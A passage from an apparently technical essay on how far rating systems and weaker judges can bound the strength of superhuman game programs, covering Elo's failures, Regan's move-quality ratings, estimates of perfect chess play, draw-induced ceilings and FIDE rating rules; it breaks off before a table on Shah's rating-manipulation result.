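Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each player uses its early moves to signal an identity number. Both players then look up in a fixed table which of them should win, and play accordingly. The proof shows how much intransitivity the rules permit, but nobody would play Go this way, so testers can't use it to estimate how much to expect among players who are trying to win.

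A chain of opponents from a weak observer to a very strong program has to pass through the middle skill levels, where cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) tend to be most common. The links between stronger players may be more reliable, but the evidence for this comes mostly from tiny games and from players that share the same search methods. Even a very strong program can be part of a cycle, as KataGo beats amateurs but loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat.

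### Good predictions from a false model

Elo's model is false for nearly every game that anyone has checked, but its predictions are hard to improve on. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested it on eight collections of results, including 11.6 million online chess games and 190,000 professional tennis matches. In most cases they split the games at random into two halves and fitted ratings to each. If the model were true, adding the ratings from one half would not improve predictions for the other half that already used its own ratings. The added ratings did improve the predictions, and the researchers rejected the model for all eight collections, using other tests where this one was inconclusive. With millions of games, however, such a test can detect errors too small to matter.

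They then compared how well different systems predicted each game from the earlier ones. The next table gives the average logarithmic loss. Lower is better, and always guessing 50 percent scores 0.693. Elo2k gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles. The pairwise method uses each pair's past win rate instead of ratings.

| Game | Games per player | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
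| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.639 | not reported |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Tang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A system's total loss is the error that would remain with its best possible settings, plus the error added by having to learn those settings from the games. Elo has only one number per player to learn, so it does well when players have few games each. The more flexible systems did better than Elo on Hearthstone, a card game, where the "players" were 27 types of deck with thousands of games each.

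Elo is a good way to forecast a match between similar players. An error of 20 points changes the expected score by only about 3 percentage points when the players are evenly matched, and a simple system that is slightly wrong can predict better than a flexible one fitted to too few games. If both players are on a well-connected list and play in ordinary ways, their ratings are probably the best available guide to the result.

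The loss of 0.639 is much weaker evidence about predictions for distant players. Online sites mostly pair people of similar rating, and Bertrand and colleagues note that Lichess, the source of the chess games, usually has few games between low-ranked and high-ranked players. A perfect forecaster would average a loss of 0.639 if every game had a 66 percent favourite, which corresponds to a rating gap of less than 120 points. A system could achieve this average while being badly wrong about the rare matches between players 800 points apart.

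Bertrand and colleagues examined 4.7 million Lichess games between players rated at least 2400 and opponents rated at least 2200. They described each player by a strength and a consistency. In their model, the rating gap between two players is the difference in their strengths multiplied by both players' consistencies, so a more consistent player more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones.

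When the data included only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the fitted model contained no cycles. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess, even when the data included only pairs with more than 200 meetings. The consistency number gives testers a reason to be cautious about programs that sometimes blunder at random. These programs' results against weak players reflect low consistency as well as limited strength, and Elo does not distinguish the two.

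### Lists that no game connects

Some groups of ratings have no intermediate opponents linking them. In *Real engine ELO*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, De Billoëz (2026) pointed out that Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3800 at blitz, where games are very short, and 3600 at the slower rapid speed. He concluded that at least one of the ratings had to be wrong. John Kominek, who measures chess programs as a hobby, replied that the blitz and rapid lists were unconnected pools, and that each could be accurate for its own members.

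The difference therefore doesn't mean that Stockfish plays 200 points better when it has less time. A claim that it is "no stronger than 3700" would be true on one list and false on the other. Subtracting 200 points from every blitz rating wouldn't reconcile the two lists. According to Kominek, the gaps between programs widen at fast speeds and shrink at slow ones, where the programs make fewer mistakes.

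Organisers can connect two pools of players by arranging games between them. SSDF, an older rating list for chess computers, kept its scale continuous by matching old machines against new ones whenever it upgraded. It still lowered all its ratings by 100 points in 2000, because the top of the list was too high compared with humans.

In the same thread, Kominek described from memory a ladder he had built in January 2023 from different versions of Stockfish. The programs played one another in a large, well-connected tournament at up to 262,144 positions per move. Above that, each version played only against itself with a different number of positions, up to 537 million per move. Stockfish 10 and 11 reached ratings above 4000, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3600. If these ratings were comparable, the old versions would be hundreds of points stronger than the new ones, which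 Kominek regarded as obviously false.

Kominek checked one such comparison directly. The ladders had put Stockfish 10 above Stockfish 11, but when the two met at the highest setting, Stockfish 11 won 123 games, drew 475 and lost 50, a lead of about 39 rating points. He attributes the larger discrepancy to the newer versions always being able to hold a draw from some of the starting positions, which limited how far a stronger copy could pull ahead. He concluded that he should keep different versions as strongly connected as possible in his own testing, because otherwise systematic errors can be much larger than the estimated error margins.

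### Turning a summed gap into an upper bound

The best ladders have several routes from bottom to top that go through different kinds of player. If the rating gaps along each route add up to similar totals, the total is a reasonable estimate of how the top program would do against an ordinary player at the bottom. To turn the estimate into an upper bound, testers have to add one margin for random error and another for the possibility that adding the gaps misstates the true difference.

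Testers can use Balduzzi and colleagues' triangles to estimate how large the margin should be. On a ladder with six links, the summed gap differs from the direct gap by the combined discrepancy around five triangles. If no triangle were off by more than 30 points, a ladder totalling 1,200 points would support an upper bound of 1,350, before any allowance for random error. Testers can check the smallest triangles by also matching each player against the one two rungs below. But one of the five triangles always has the unplayed match between top and bottom as a side, so the margin includes an unmeasured discrepancy.

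Playing that match helps only if the ladder has overestimated the gap. If the ladder predicts a gap of 1,200 points and the program is really just 600 points ahead, the observer will win about 31 games in 1,000, which clearly exposes the error. If the true gap is 1,200 points or more, the observer may well win no games. That result would set no upper limit on the gap, so the tester would have to rely on additivity alone to rule out a larger one.

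## Weaker observers as judges of moves

Even if a program wins every game, an observer can grade its recorded moves without playing it, and may find mistakes. There are also many more moves than games to judge. Regan estimates that a game contains about 30 important decisions, so 50 games provide about 1,500.

A grader who is weaker than the player may mark good moves as mistakes. Chess is a good place to find out how much this matters, because researchers have graded millions of moves by players with known ratings.

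### From graded moves to a rating

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) graded moves with Rybka 3, the top-rated chess program of the late 2000s. An earlier study by Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko had compared each move only with the move the grading program rated best. Regan and Haworth wanted to account for the player's other options, so they had Rybka evaluate up to 50 legal moves in each position, which took six to eight hours per game. They excluded the first eight turns, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

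The values are in pawns. If the best move is worth +0.50 and the player chooses one worth +0.30, the raw error is 0.20. Players of all levels make larger raw errors when one side is ahead, so the model shrinks errors in lopsided positions. When both values favour the player, the scaled error is

δ = ln(1 + value of best move) − ln(1 + value of chosen move)

Giving up 0.20 costs 0.18 in a level position but only 0.11 when the player is a pawn ahead.

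The model then predicts how often a player will choose each move. If p0 is the probability of choosing the best move, an inferior move has probability

p = p0^(1/y), where y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

A bigger error makes y smaller, which makes p smaller, and the model sets p0 so that the probabilities of all the moves add to one. Two numbers describe the player. Sensitivity, s, is lower for players who notice smaller differences between moves, and consistency, c, is higher for players who reliably avoid bad moves. Regan and Haworth's values were s = 0.078 and c = 0.503 for 2700-rated players, and s = 0.165 and c = 0.431 for 1600-rated players. In a level position with only two legal moves, one of them worse by 0.20, the model predicts that the 2700 player will find the better move about 74 percent of the time and the 1600 player about 67 percent.

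To rate someone, Regan finds the s and c that best fit that person's moves. He then uses them to predict the person's average scaled error on what he calls the Solitaire Set, a fixed set of positions from the world championships of 2005 to 2007. This compares all players on the same positions, even if some had easier ones in their own games.

| Players' Elo rating | Predicted average error |
|---|---|
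| 2700 | 0.0572 |
| 2600 | 0.0624 |
| 2500 | 0.0689 |
| 2400 | 0.0749 |
| 2300 | 0.0843 |
| 2200 | 0.0883 |

A straight line through these six groups converts any average error into what Regan calls an Intrinsic Performance Rating:

IPR = 3571 − 15413 × average error

Each additional hundredth of a pawn lowers the rating by about 154 points. For the 1972 world championship match, the formula gives Bobby Fischer a rating of 2650 based on 680 moves, with a cautious 95 percent range of 2434 to 2867. His Elo rating was 2785.

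The IPR doesn't use the results of the games being graded, but it still depends on a pool of rated players, because the line was fitted to FIDE ratings. Quiet play can also raise it. Karpov and Kasparov were rated 2705 and 2715 during their 1984 match, yet their combined IPR for games 10 to 29 was 3002. Regan warns in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that the IPR measures accuracy more than the difficulty of the problems a player sets the opponent.

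### What zero error means

Regan's figure of just under 3600 for perfect play comes from the IPR formula, which gives a player with an average error of zero a rating of 3571. No one can have an average error below zero, so the formula cannot produce a higher rating, even if the true rating of perfect play were 4500.

The number also depends on a long extrapolation. It lies 871 rating points above the strongest of the groups used to fit the line, which span only 500 rating points. Even if the relation is exactly linear, the scatter of the six data points leaves a 95 percent margin of about 140 rating points either way.

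A larger problem is that zero error means complete agreement with the grader. Regan says the IPR "is really measuring similarity to RYBKA 3". Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka would play at only a 2650 to 2700 level at the search depth they used. A player who always chose Rybka's first choice at that depth would have an IPR of 3571, so the method would overrate a copy of its own grader by about 900 points. A perfect player would get a lower rating than the copy if it ever chose a move that Rybka considered inferior.

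In *A Strange Horizon* (2019), Regan reasonably defends the extrapolation by arguing that players rated between 1500 and 2500 are enough to determine the intercept, which is the rating at zero error. The grading program is clearly stronger than these players, and the straight line fits them almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the grades are meaningful within that range, but it doesn't show that the same line continues for another thousand points.

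A reader of *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016) objected that the intercept might be the engine's own rating, and Regan replied that it estimates perfect play "as judged by the engine". He added that stronger engines and deeper searches had generally lowered the intercept. One possible reason is that weaker engines find mistakes where there are none. If an engine wrongly adds 0.005 pawns to every player's average error, the line's intercept rises by 77 points.

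### From 3,200 to more than 5,000

If the intercept were a property of chess alone, different ways of grading moves should give similar values for it. Regan has tried several since 2012 and compares some of the results in his seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025).

| Regan's fit | Rating at a perfect mark |
|---|---|
| Scaled error, Rybka 3, 2012 | 3571 |
| Raw error, 2016 | under 3200 |
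| Scaled error, same games, 2016 | near 3400 |
| Scaled error, straight line, 2019 | under 3300 |
| Scaled error, quadratic curve, same games, 2019 | about 3500 |
| Scaled error, straight line, games from July to December 2024 | 3193 |
| Scaled error, quadratic curve, games from January 2025 | near 3500 |
| Online blitz games, on Chess.com's rating scale | over 4600 |
| Full agreement with the engine's first choice | above 5000 |

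The two fits from 2016 used the same 2.9 million positions. Both lines explained more than 99 percent of the variation, but scaling the errors raised the intercept by about 200 points. Regan remarks that he could have stopped at the raw errors and claimed, from a very large data set, that perfect play has a rating of 3200. The programs he used as graders had published ratings above that limit, at 3337 and 3354.

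Differences in rating scale and playing speed explain some of the spread. Chess.com's ratings run at least 200 points above FIDE's, and Regan estimates that playing at blitz speed lowers the quality of moves by more than 600 points. Subtracting both brings 4600 down to about 3800. He also expects perfect play to fall between 3500 and 4000 for a separate reason, which is how often strong programs can draw. But if testers need that reason to decide which intercept to believe, the graded moves alone don't provide the upper bound.

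The rating above 5000 comes from requiring a perfect player to agree with the engine on every move. Even the top programs agree with one another only about 75 percent of the time. In *A Strange Horizon*, human agreement ranged from about 35 percent for novices to just over 60 percent for world champions. When Regan fitted a quadratic curve to these figures, the rating peaked near 3000 at just under 75 percent agreement and then fell, reaching 1950 at 100 percent. He calls that result "ludicrous" and thinks the peak marks where his method stops working.

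### Where the grades lose their meaning

Regan's notes put the limit of resolution at about 3100, above which he says the data meet a "horizon of noise" and any estimate needs other evidence. The program that analyzes the moves runs with limited time and depth, at a level he estimates as 3100 to 3200. He hasn't measured this formally, but in the same mode it scored over 75 percent against a version of another program, Toga II, that its programmer rated at about 2900.

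Suppose two players reach the same position. The stronger one makes a quiet move whose advantage appears only many moves later, and the weaker one makes an obvious capture. An observer weaker than the stronger player could wrongly grade the capture as the better move.

| Move | Value after a shallow search | Value after a deep search |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player's quiet move | +0.20 | +0.90 |
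| Weaker player's capture | +0.50 | +0.50 |

The shallow grader scores the quiet move as a loss of 0.30 pawns, a scaled error of 0.22. If this is one of 30 graded moves, it adds 0.0074 to the average error. Putting that average straight into Regan's formula lowers the stronger player's rating by about 115 points. The deep grader instead gives the weaker player a scaled error of 0.24, which lowers that player's rating by about 121 points. If the other 29 moves are identical, the shallow grader ranks the players in the wrong order. Grading more games won't correct this if the stronger player finds a similar move in every game.

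In the late 1970s, Bratko and Daniel Kopec built a test of 24 chess positions. In the one they considered hardest, Stockfish 8, a modern engine, settles on the key move only when its search reaches depth 26. A grader that stopped at depth 20 might mark that move as a mistake.

Regan and Haworth recognised that a deeper search makes some moves look better and others look worse. They suggested that the two effects might cancel over a large sample. That seems plausible for players who see no further than the grader. For a player who sees further, both effects lower the grade, because the grader penalises the player for finding strengths and avoiding traps that the grader misses.

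AlphaZero's match against Stockfish provides a small real-world test. Regan graded the ten games that AlphaZero's developers had released by the time of *Truth From Zero?* (2017), all of them AlphaZero wins. He graded them with Komodo and a version of Stockfish running on much weaker hardware than the one in the match.

| Grader | Agreement with AlphaZero | Agreement with losing Stockfish | AlphaZero's average error | Losing Stockfish's average error |
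|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo 11.2 | 59.5% | 68.5% | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| Stockfish 8 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 0.023 | 0.024 |

AlphaZero won all ten games, but its moves matched both graders' choices less often than its opponent's did. Its average error was lower than its opponent's, but only barely when Stockfish was the grader. Regan thought ten games were too few to support a conclusion, and that AlphaZero's error might be lower simply because it won every game.

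Regan's ratings of earlier programs show a similar ceiling over a longer period. Hydra had an IPR of 3160 for a match in 2005, Junior 3065 for the 2011 computer world championship and Jonny 2970 for the 2015 event, each with a margin of 110 to 120 points. These ratings show no improvement in the best computer chess over the decade, even though Regan also reports an experiment in which a current program on a smartphone easily beat a program from ten years earlier running on hardware fifty times faster.

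A weaker observer can still recognise some kinds of strength. In *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025) sorted Go players into eleven groups, up to 9 dan, the top rank on the server they used. Their estimator included models trained to imitate human players of different ranks. Models of 1-dan players separated 8-dan from 9-dan players better than models of 7-dan players did, because 9-dan players made more moves that a 1-dan player would be unlikely to choose.

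With 20 games, the full estimator put players in the correct group 91.7 percent of the time. Leaving out the imitation models lowered this to 86.4 percent, while leaving out the average loss, as judged by a strong program, changed almost nothing. However, the estimator had to learn from players of known rank that these unusual moves were signs of skill. It also had no group above 9 dan, so it could not place a program higher than that.

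### When no games can correct the judge

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim makes a more general argument from the history of chess. In 1970, testers could have asked grandmasters to grade the moves of a program such as Mac Hack VI, which was good enough to win some tournaments but much weaker than a grandmaster. He thinks the grades would have ranked programs correctly for decades. They would have started to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won, and would have been meaningless ten years later.

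Testers noticed the improvement because programs played one another. Manheim argues that many other fields have no equivalent competition. When answers are graded against those of human experts, a system that is better than the experts can lose marks for being right. People who vote on language models' answers can also mark down a correct answer.

One of his examples is a system that diagnoses cancer from a scan where no doctor can see it. A test based on doctors' diagnoses would count this as an error. If the patient develops visible cancer a year later, the test could be corrected, but only if someone checks the patient's record. Treatment advice is harder to check, since doctors may reject advice that looks dangerous and so never learn whether it would have worked. A randomised trial could in principle settle the question, but someone would have to approve giving patients a treatment that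 their doctors believe is harmful.

Regan's results support Manheim's main point but suggest that the failure is gradual. Rybka's grades rose smoothly with the ratings of human players up to 2700, although Rybka was no stronger than the best of them at the depth used. A grader can spend hours on each game and average over thousands of moves, which makes up for some lack of skill but not for a consistent failure to understand why the better moves are better.

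An endgame from the 1970s illustrates both the problem and one solution. When a king and rook defended against a king and queen, players assumed the rook had to stay close to its king. The computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated every position in this ending and found that the rook could often move away safely and hold out for up to 31 moves. A human grader following the accepted rule would have marked some of the best defensive moves as blunders. In 1978 Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win the ending against his program, Belle, within the 50 moves the rules allowed. Browne failed at his first attempt, but after extensive study he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move.

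### Answers that a weaker judge can check

Manheim accepts that the problem is smaller in mathematics, because people can check proofs they could not have found. Some chess claims can be checked in the same way. *Truth From Zero?* compares the statement that White can win in 15 moves to a theorem. To prove it, a program has to supply a winning reply to every possible defence. A judge who knows only the rules can then check, without understanding why the moves are good, that every move is legal and every line ends in checkmate, though the number of lines may be enormous.

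A proof of this kind gives only a lower bound on what the program can do. If the program produces no proof, a weak judge usually can't tell whether the program missed a win or no win existed. An upper bound requires a judge who can recognise failures as well as successes.

Endgame tables give the result of perfect play from every position they cover, so a judge with no skill at chess can look up whether a move kept a win or threw it away. Programmers in Moscow have completed tables for all positions with up to seven pieces, including some in which the win takes more than 500 moves. Regan proposes testing AlphaZero on such positions without giving it access to the tables.

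Suppose a program gets 100 randomly chosen winning positions and wins only 40 of them against perfect defence. We can then be 95 percent confident that its true success rate on such positions is below 50 percent. This bound doesn't depend on any player's opinion or on a rating curve, but it applies only to positions with seven or fewer of the 32 pieces that start a game of chess.

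## Ceilings set by perfect play, draws and the field of opponents

Endgame tables supply perfect play in chess once seven or fewer pieces remain. In a few simpler games, a program can play perfectly from the first move. Its results show the game ceiling, the limit set by the game itself, because no one can do better than perfect play. Most ratings instead level off at a measurement ceiling, above which the available opponents, judges or tasks no longer separate stronger systems. A rating chart goes flat at either ceiling, but a program at the measurement ceiling may still be improving quickly.

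### Perfect play at zero

Hex is a board game that cannot end in a draw. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped grid, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex using AlphaZero's self-play method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Jones used no larger boards because MoHex, an existing Hex program, plays perfectly only up to 9 by 9.

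The Elo scale has no natural zero, so Jones fixed MoHex's rating at zero. Every other rating then measures how far a network falls short of perfect play. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and matched them against one another, with 1,024 games per pair.

Ratings followed a similar path on every board. A network began at the level of random play, improved steeply once training had used enough computation, and then levelled off. During the steep part, ten times as much computation raised the best achievable rating by about 500 points. The best networks levelled off at a rating of about zero, and on the largest board they came within 50 points of that rating after roughly three hours of training on a single graphics card.

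Jones confirmed this by playing the top networks against MoHex for 128 games, and the score was even. That result has a 90 percent range of about 50 rating points on either side. No one can outscore a perfect player when both take each colour equally often, so the upper half of that range is impossible and the networks were at most about 50 points short of perfect play.

Hex also allows a stricter test. Jones left out the usual rule that lets the second player swap sides, and without it the first player can always force a win. A perfect player therefore always wins when it moves first, so any player that loses after moving first must have made a mistake.

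Without MoHex, the ratings would show only the differences between networks, and the same curves would be much harder to interpret. A plateau at −600, where a network had reached its own limit, would look like a plateau at zero, where it had reached the game's limit.

Jones describes the distance from random to perfect play as a property of the game. Jones writes that it grows by 500 points with each step in board size, but the line fitted to the data has a slope of 270 points per step. That line puts random play about 1,860 points below perfect play on the largest board. These figures all come from adding up rating gaps between networks of one family, so they depend on the assumption that such gaps can be added.

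The computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that continued, a 13-by-13 board would need about 2,400 times as much computation as a 9-by-9 board. MoHex could not be used to confirm that the networks played perfectly on the 13-by-13 board.

### Four estimates for chess

There is no perfect chess player whose rating could be set to zero as a reference point, so the rating of perfect play has to be estimated indirectly. Regan's estimates, based on fits to move quality, range from 3,200 to above 5,000. Estimates from four other arguments span an even wider range.

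| Argument | Rating of perfect play | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A random player sometimes plays perfectly | at most 25,300 | games last 40 moves |
| A sensible player sometimes plays perfectly | at most 10,640 | one of three sensible moves always holds the draw |
| Draws become more common with strength | at least 5,237 | a straight line continues to 100 percent |
| Deeper search adds rating points | about 6,870 | every extra move searched adds the same amount |

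A player who picks legal moves at random will, extremely rarely, get through a whole game without a mistake. Suppose that perfect play leads to a draw, that a game lasts 40 moves, and that only one of the 35 legal moves in each position holds the draw. The random player's expected score is then at least

E = 0.5 × 35^(−40) ≈ 8.6 × 10^(−63)

Elo's formula converts this to a gap of about 24,800 points. The gap is the same if one side can force a win, because the random player can then earn a full point instead of half a point, but only in the half of its games where it has the winning side. One tournament of deliberately odd chess programs rated a random player at 477, which puts perfect play at no more than about 25,300. *LLM CHESS* rated its random player about 600 points lower, a small difference compared with the gap.

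The assumed length of the game matters much more. *God's Chess Rating*, a blog post that makes the same argument, assumes about 20 possible moves per turn and 20 turns per game, and the formula then gives a gap of only 10,500 points. With 35 legal moves, each additional turn adds 618 points. Games between computers in one large collection averaged 64 moves, which raises the gap to about 39,600. A perfect player might also prolong the game to give the random player more chances to go wrong. The rules of chess force every game to end, but only after thousands of moves, and a bound calculated from that maximum would be in the millions.

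The second argument replaces the random player with one who avoids ridiculous moves, such as giving away a queen, and chooses at random among three sensible ones. This player's expected score against perfect play is at least 0.5 × 3^(−40), so the rating gap between them is at most about 7,750 points. Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating of 2882 is the highest in history, is surely stronger than this player, so perfect play can be rated no higher than about 10,640.

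This figure is lower only because it rests on the assumption that one of the three sensible moves will hold the draw. That is doubtful, because a perfect opponent would look for positions in which none of them does. The ending that Thompson solved, with its surprising rook moves, shows that such positions are plausible.

Both arguments also apply the logistic Elo formula to probabilities that no one will ever observe. Elo's original bell curve would turn the same two scores into gaps of about 4,700 and 2,600 points instead of 24,800 and 7,750. Real games can help testers choose between the two curves for players 800 points apart, but there are no data for players 5,000 points apart.

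Stronger players draw more often. Jeremy Rutman fitted a straight line to the draw rates of humans and programs, and it reaches 100 percent at a rating of 5,237. If chess is a draw with best play, and players below that rating still beat each other occasionally, they must be making mistakes. This gives a lower bound for the rating of perfect play, so it doesn't limit how strong a program could be. The straight line is also unreliable near the top, because draw rates cannot pass 100 percent and could level off toward it without ever reaching it.

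For the last estimate, Ferreira (2013) had the program Houdini play 24,000 games against itself while searching between 6 and 20 plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one player. A comparison with grandmasters put the 20-ply version at 2894, and each extra ply was worth about 66.3 points. If most games end within 80 plies, a program that searched that far would see to the end, and its rating would be

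2894 + 60 × 66.3 = 6872

With games of 128 plies, the same calculation gives about 10,050. But a program that evaluates positions well may start playing perfectly long before it can search to the end of the game, after which deeper search would add nothing. The value of an extra ply may also shrink steadily, as it seemed to in Kominek's tests of newer Stockfish versions.

Only the comparison with a random player comes close to a proof, but the limit it sets is more than 20,000 points above the best existing programs, so it can't help a tester show that a program is weak.

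### More than one perfect player

All four estimates assume that perfect play has a single rating. But many different strategies count as perfect, because a player only has to avoid moves that worsen the result it can get against best replies.

Suppose again that chess is a draw with best play, and that a program with a complete table for all 32 pieces chooses at random among the moves that keep the draw. If most first moves keep it, the program would be as likely to push a rook's pawn one square as to advance a central pawn. It would keep giving away small advantages until its position was so bad that only a few moves held the draw, and then it would always play one of them. Stockfish would probably be in little danger of losing at any point, and nearly every game between them would end in a draw.

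A player who draws every game gets a performance rating equal to the average rating of its opponents, so a perfect player that drew every game against programs rated 3600 would perform at about 3600. If it instead played grandmasters rated 2700, won 3 games in 100 and drew the rest, its score of 51.5 percent would correspond to a rating of about 2710. Stockfish sometimes makes mistakes, but it would be rated far higher after playing the same grandmasters because it would beat them in most games.

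Another program could use the table only to exclude losing moves and let Stockfish choose among the rest. It would be equally perfect and win many more games. A program with data on its opponent's habits could do better still by picking the drawing move that this opponent was most likely to answer badly, much as programs built to give queen odds do against humans.

The best response to Stockfish, meaning the strategy that scores highest against it, might include a losing move if Stockfish reliably misses the refutation. A player using that strategy could score 90 percent against Stockfish, while the random drawing player scored 51 percent, and still score no more than 50 percent against the random drawing player. Elo's model cannot fit all three results, because the first two would put the exploiting player about 370 points ahead of the random drawing player.

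A slight change to the game could single out one perfect strategy: once in 100,000 turns, a random legal move replaces the player's choice. Positions that are all drawn in ordinary chess would then have slightly different values, because a random move does more harm in some than in others, and there would probably be only one best strategy. That strategy would suit opponents who make mistakes at random. Humans and programs make mistakes for other reasons, so a different perfect player might still earn more points against them.

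Hex has the same problem. The second player loses to a perfect opponent, so until the opponent makes a mistake, every move the second player can make counts as perfect. MoHex chooses among these moves in one way, and another perfect program that chose differently might do better or worse against weak networks. The zero on Jones's scale is reliable for networks that match MoHex, but less reliable for measuring the gap between perfect play and much weaker players.

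Nobody can run these experiments on full chess, but researchers could run a small version with the seven-piece tables. Several table-based players, each with its own way of choosing among drawing moves, would play the same opponents from drawn endings. If their ratings differed by hundreds of points, the objection would matter in practice.

The ceiling set by the game is therefore a limit on scores. If colours alternate, no opponent can average more than half the points against a perfect player, whichever perfect strategy that player uses. The number of points a perfect player scores against the other players, and so its rating, depends on its style and on who is in the pool.

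### How draws squeeze the top of the scale

Draws can limit measurable rating gaps well before anyone plays perfectly. Suppose two players draw a share d of their games and the stronger one wins all the others. The stronger player's score is then 1 − d/2, and Elo's formula converts this score into the largest rating gap that such results can support.

| Games drawn | Best possible score | Largest rating gap |
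|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 80% | 60% | 70 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 99% | 50.5% | 3 |

Glickman (2025) reports in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* that the best correspondence chess players already draw 95 percent of their games. They may spend weeks on a move and can usually consult chess engines. A player who drew 95 percent of games against such an opponent and won the rest would be rated only about 17 points higher.

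Larger rating gaps between these players tend to disappear. A player rated 50 points above an opponent has an expected score of 57 percent. If 95 percent of their games are draws, that player can score at most 52.5 percent, and so loses rating points even after winning all the rest. Glickman reports that the top ratings stagnated and no longer distinguished elite players well. The International Correspondence Chess Federation asked him for a replacement rating system in 2021 and adopted it in 2023.

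Glickman first checked how draws depend on strength, using 149,731 federation games in which the players' ratings differed by exactly 50 points. The logarithm of the odds of a draw rose almost linearly with the players' average rating, flattening slightly at the highest ratings. If the linear trend continued, the draw rate would approach 100 percent without reaching it, which is another reason to distrust Rutman's figure of 5,237.

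The new system gives each possible result a weight. If a and b are the two players' strengths, and we leave out the advantage of playing White, the weights are

win : draw : loss = e^a : e^(β0 + (1 + β1)(a + b)/2) : e^b

Here β0 sets how common draws are overall, and a positive β1 makes them more common between stronger players. The ratio of wins to losses depends only on a − b, so in this model two players can differ greatly in strength even if they draw nearly every game.

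In Glickman's model, draws are also evidence of how strong both players are. A draw between two equally rated players raises both ratings slightly, because strong players draw more often, whereas in Elo's system it changes neither rating. The effect shrinks as draws become almost certain, so the ceiling is higher but still exists. The method also relies on draws meaning the same thing throughout the pool, since two weak players who kept agreeing to quick draws would gain rating points as well.

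People who test chess programs have tried leaving draws out. Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, suggested treating a draw as an unfinished contest, so that the programs play again until one wins. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the program Komodo, replied that testers call this "WILO", for wins and losses. He said its advantage was that gains do not shrink when programs get more time.

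If a program wins 4 games out of 100, draws 95 and loses 1, its score is 51.5 percent, a rating lead of 10 points. If only the decisive games count, it scored four out of five, a lead of about 241 points. But that estimate uses just five games, and two equal programs would produce a result at least this favourable to the first one about 19 percent of the time.

In the same thread, Ed Schröder recomputed a rating list without draws. Stockfish 13 came first at 4098, with 1,157 wins and 46 losses, and Stockfish 11 was about 450 points lower. The top programs looked far apart, but their ratings depended on a small number of losses. If Stockfish 13 had lost no games, its rating would have had no upper limit.

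Leaving out draws is a serious drawback for anyone who needs an upper bound. AlphaZero's match against Stockfish supported an upper limit only because some games were drawn. Without the draws, the score was 28–0, which sets no upper limit on AlphaZero's lead. Testers should keep the draws if they want to know how many points a program will score against an opponent, but may do better without them if they want to know which program makes fewer mistakes.

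Unbalanced openings can also separate strong programs. The tester starts from a position in which one side is close to winning, and each program plays both sides. Two strong programs might draw both games from the normal starting position, but from an unbalanced one the better program may win with the good side and draw with the bad side. It then scores 75 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 191 rating points. Kaufman suggested that doubling the rating gain measured this way gives a good estimate of the gain without draws.

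The programs are the same in each case, and only the openings and the treatment of draws differ. A claim that one program is at most 50 points stronger than another is incomplete without those two details.

### Points that the rules create

The rating rule that counts any gap above 400 points as 400 has both imposed a ceiling of its own and removed one that should be there.

An older FIDE handbook set the cap at 350 points. FIDE later limited how often a player could use the 400-point cap in one tournament, then lifted that limit in March 2024, as ChessBase reported. It made the exception for players rated 2650 and above after Nakamura's 11 easy wins, the third change in three years according to *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025). In rapid and blitz chess, FIDE (2024) stopped rating games with a gap of 600 points or more if either player is rated above 2600.

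A perfect player rated 2600 who wins every slow game against opponents rated 1500 would gain 0.8 points per win under FIDE's present rules, reaching 2650 after about 63 wins. At that rating, FIDE stops capping the rating gap used in the calculation. Its table gives an expected score of 100 percent for any gap above 735, so further wins would add nothing. Before October 2025, the player would have kept gaining 0.8 points per win, adding another 1,000 points after 1,250 more wins. In both cases, the final rating doesn't depend on how strong the player is, as long as the wins continue.

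Real results fall between the two rules' predictions. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, gives figures from the statistician Jeff Sonas for 199 games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents below 2000. The stronger players scored 96.5 percent, whereas the expected score was 92 percent under the cap and is up to 100 percent under the full table.

Sonas gives the example of a grandmaster who scores 12.5 out of 13 against such opponents in a month, which is about the normal result. Under the old rule, a player rated 2650 would gain about 5 points, while under the new rule a player rated just above that would lose about 5. He suggests that a cap of 500 or 600 points would probably have matched actual results better. *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) reports that, soon after the rule changed, Nakamura scored 5.5 out of 6 in a Canadian tournament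 and lost 3.4 points.

A group of players who fix their results can push a rating much further. In *Becoming the World's Highest Rated Chess Player*, Shah (2022) asks how high one player can climb if everyone starts with the same rating and the group can fix k games.

If there are only two players and one always beats the other, each win adds fewer points to the winner's rating than the one before, but it always adds some. The rating grows with the logarithm of the number of games. On the usual Elo scale, playing ten times as many games adds about 200 points.

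A larger group can arrange its ratings in steps. The players form a line, and the organiser finds the first player whose lead over the next in line is smaller than a chosen step. That player then beats the next one, and the organiser repeats the search. The top rating grows with the cube root of k, the number of games, so it roughly doubles when k rises eightfold. Shah proves that no other arrangement can do better by more than a slowly growing logarithmic factor.

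The next table applies both methods with a K of 20 and no cap on rating gaps.

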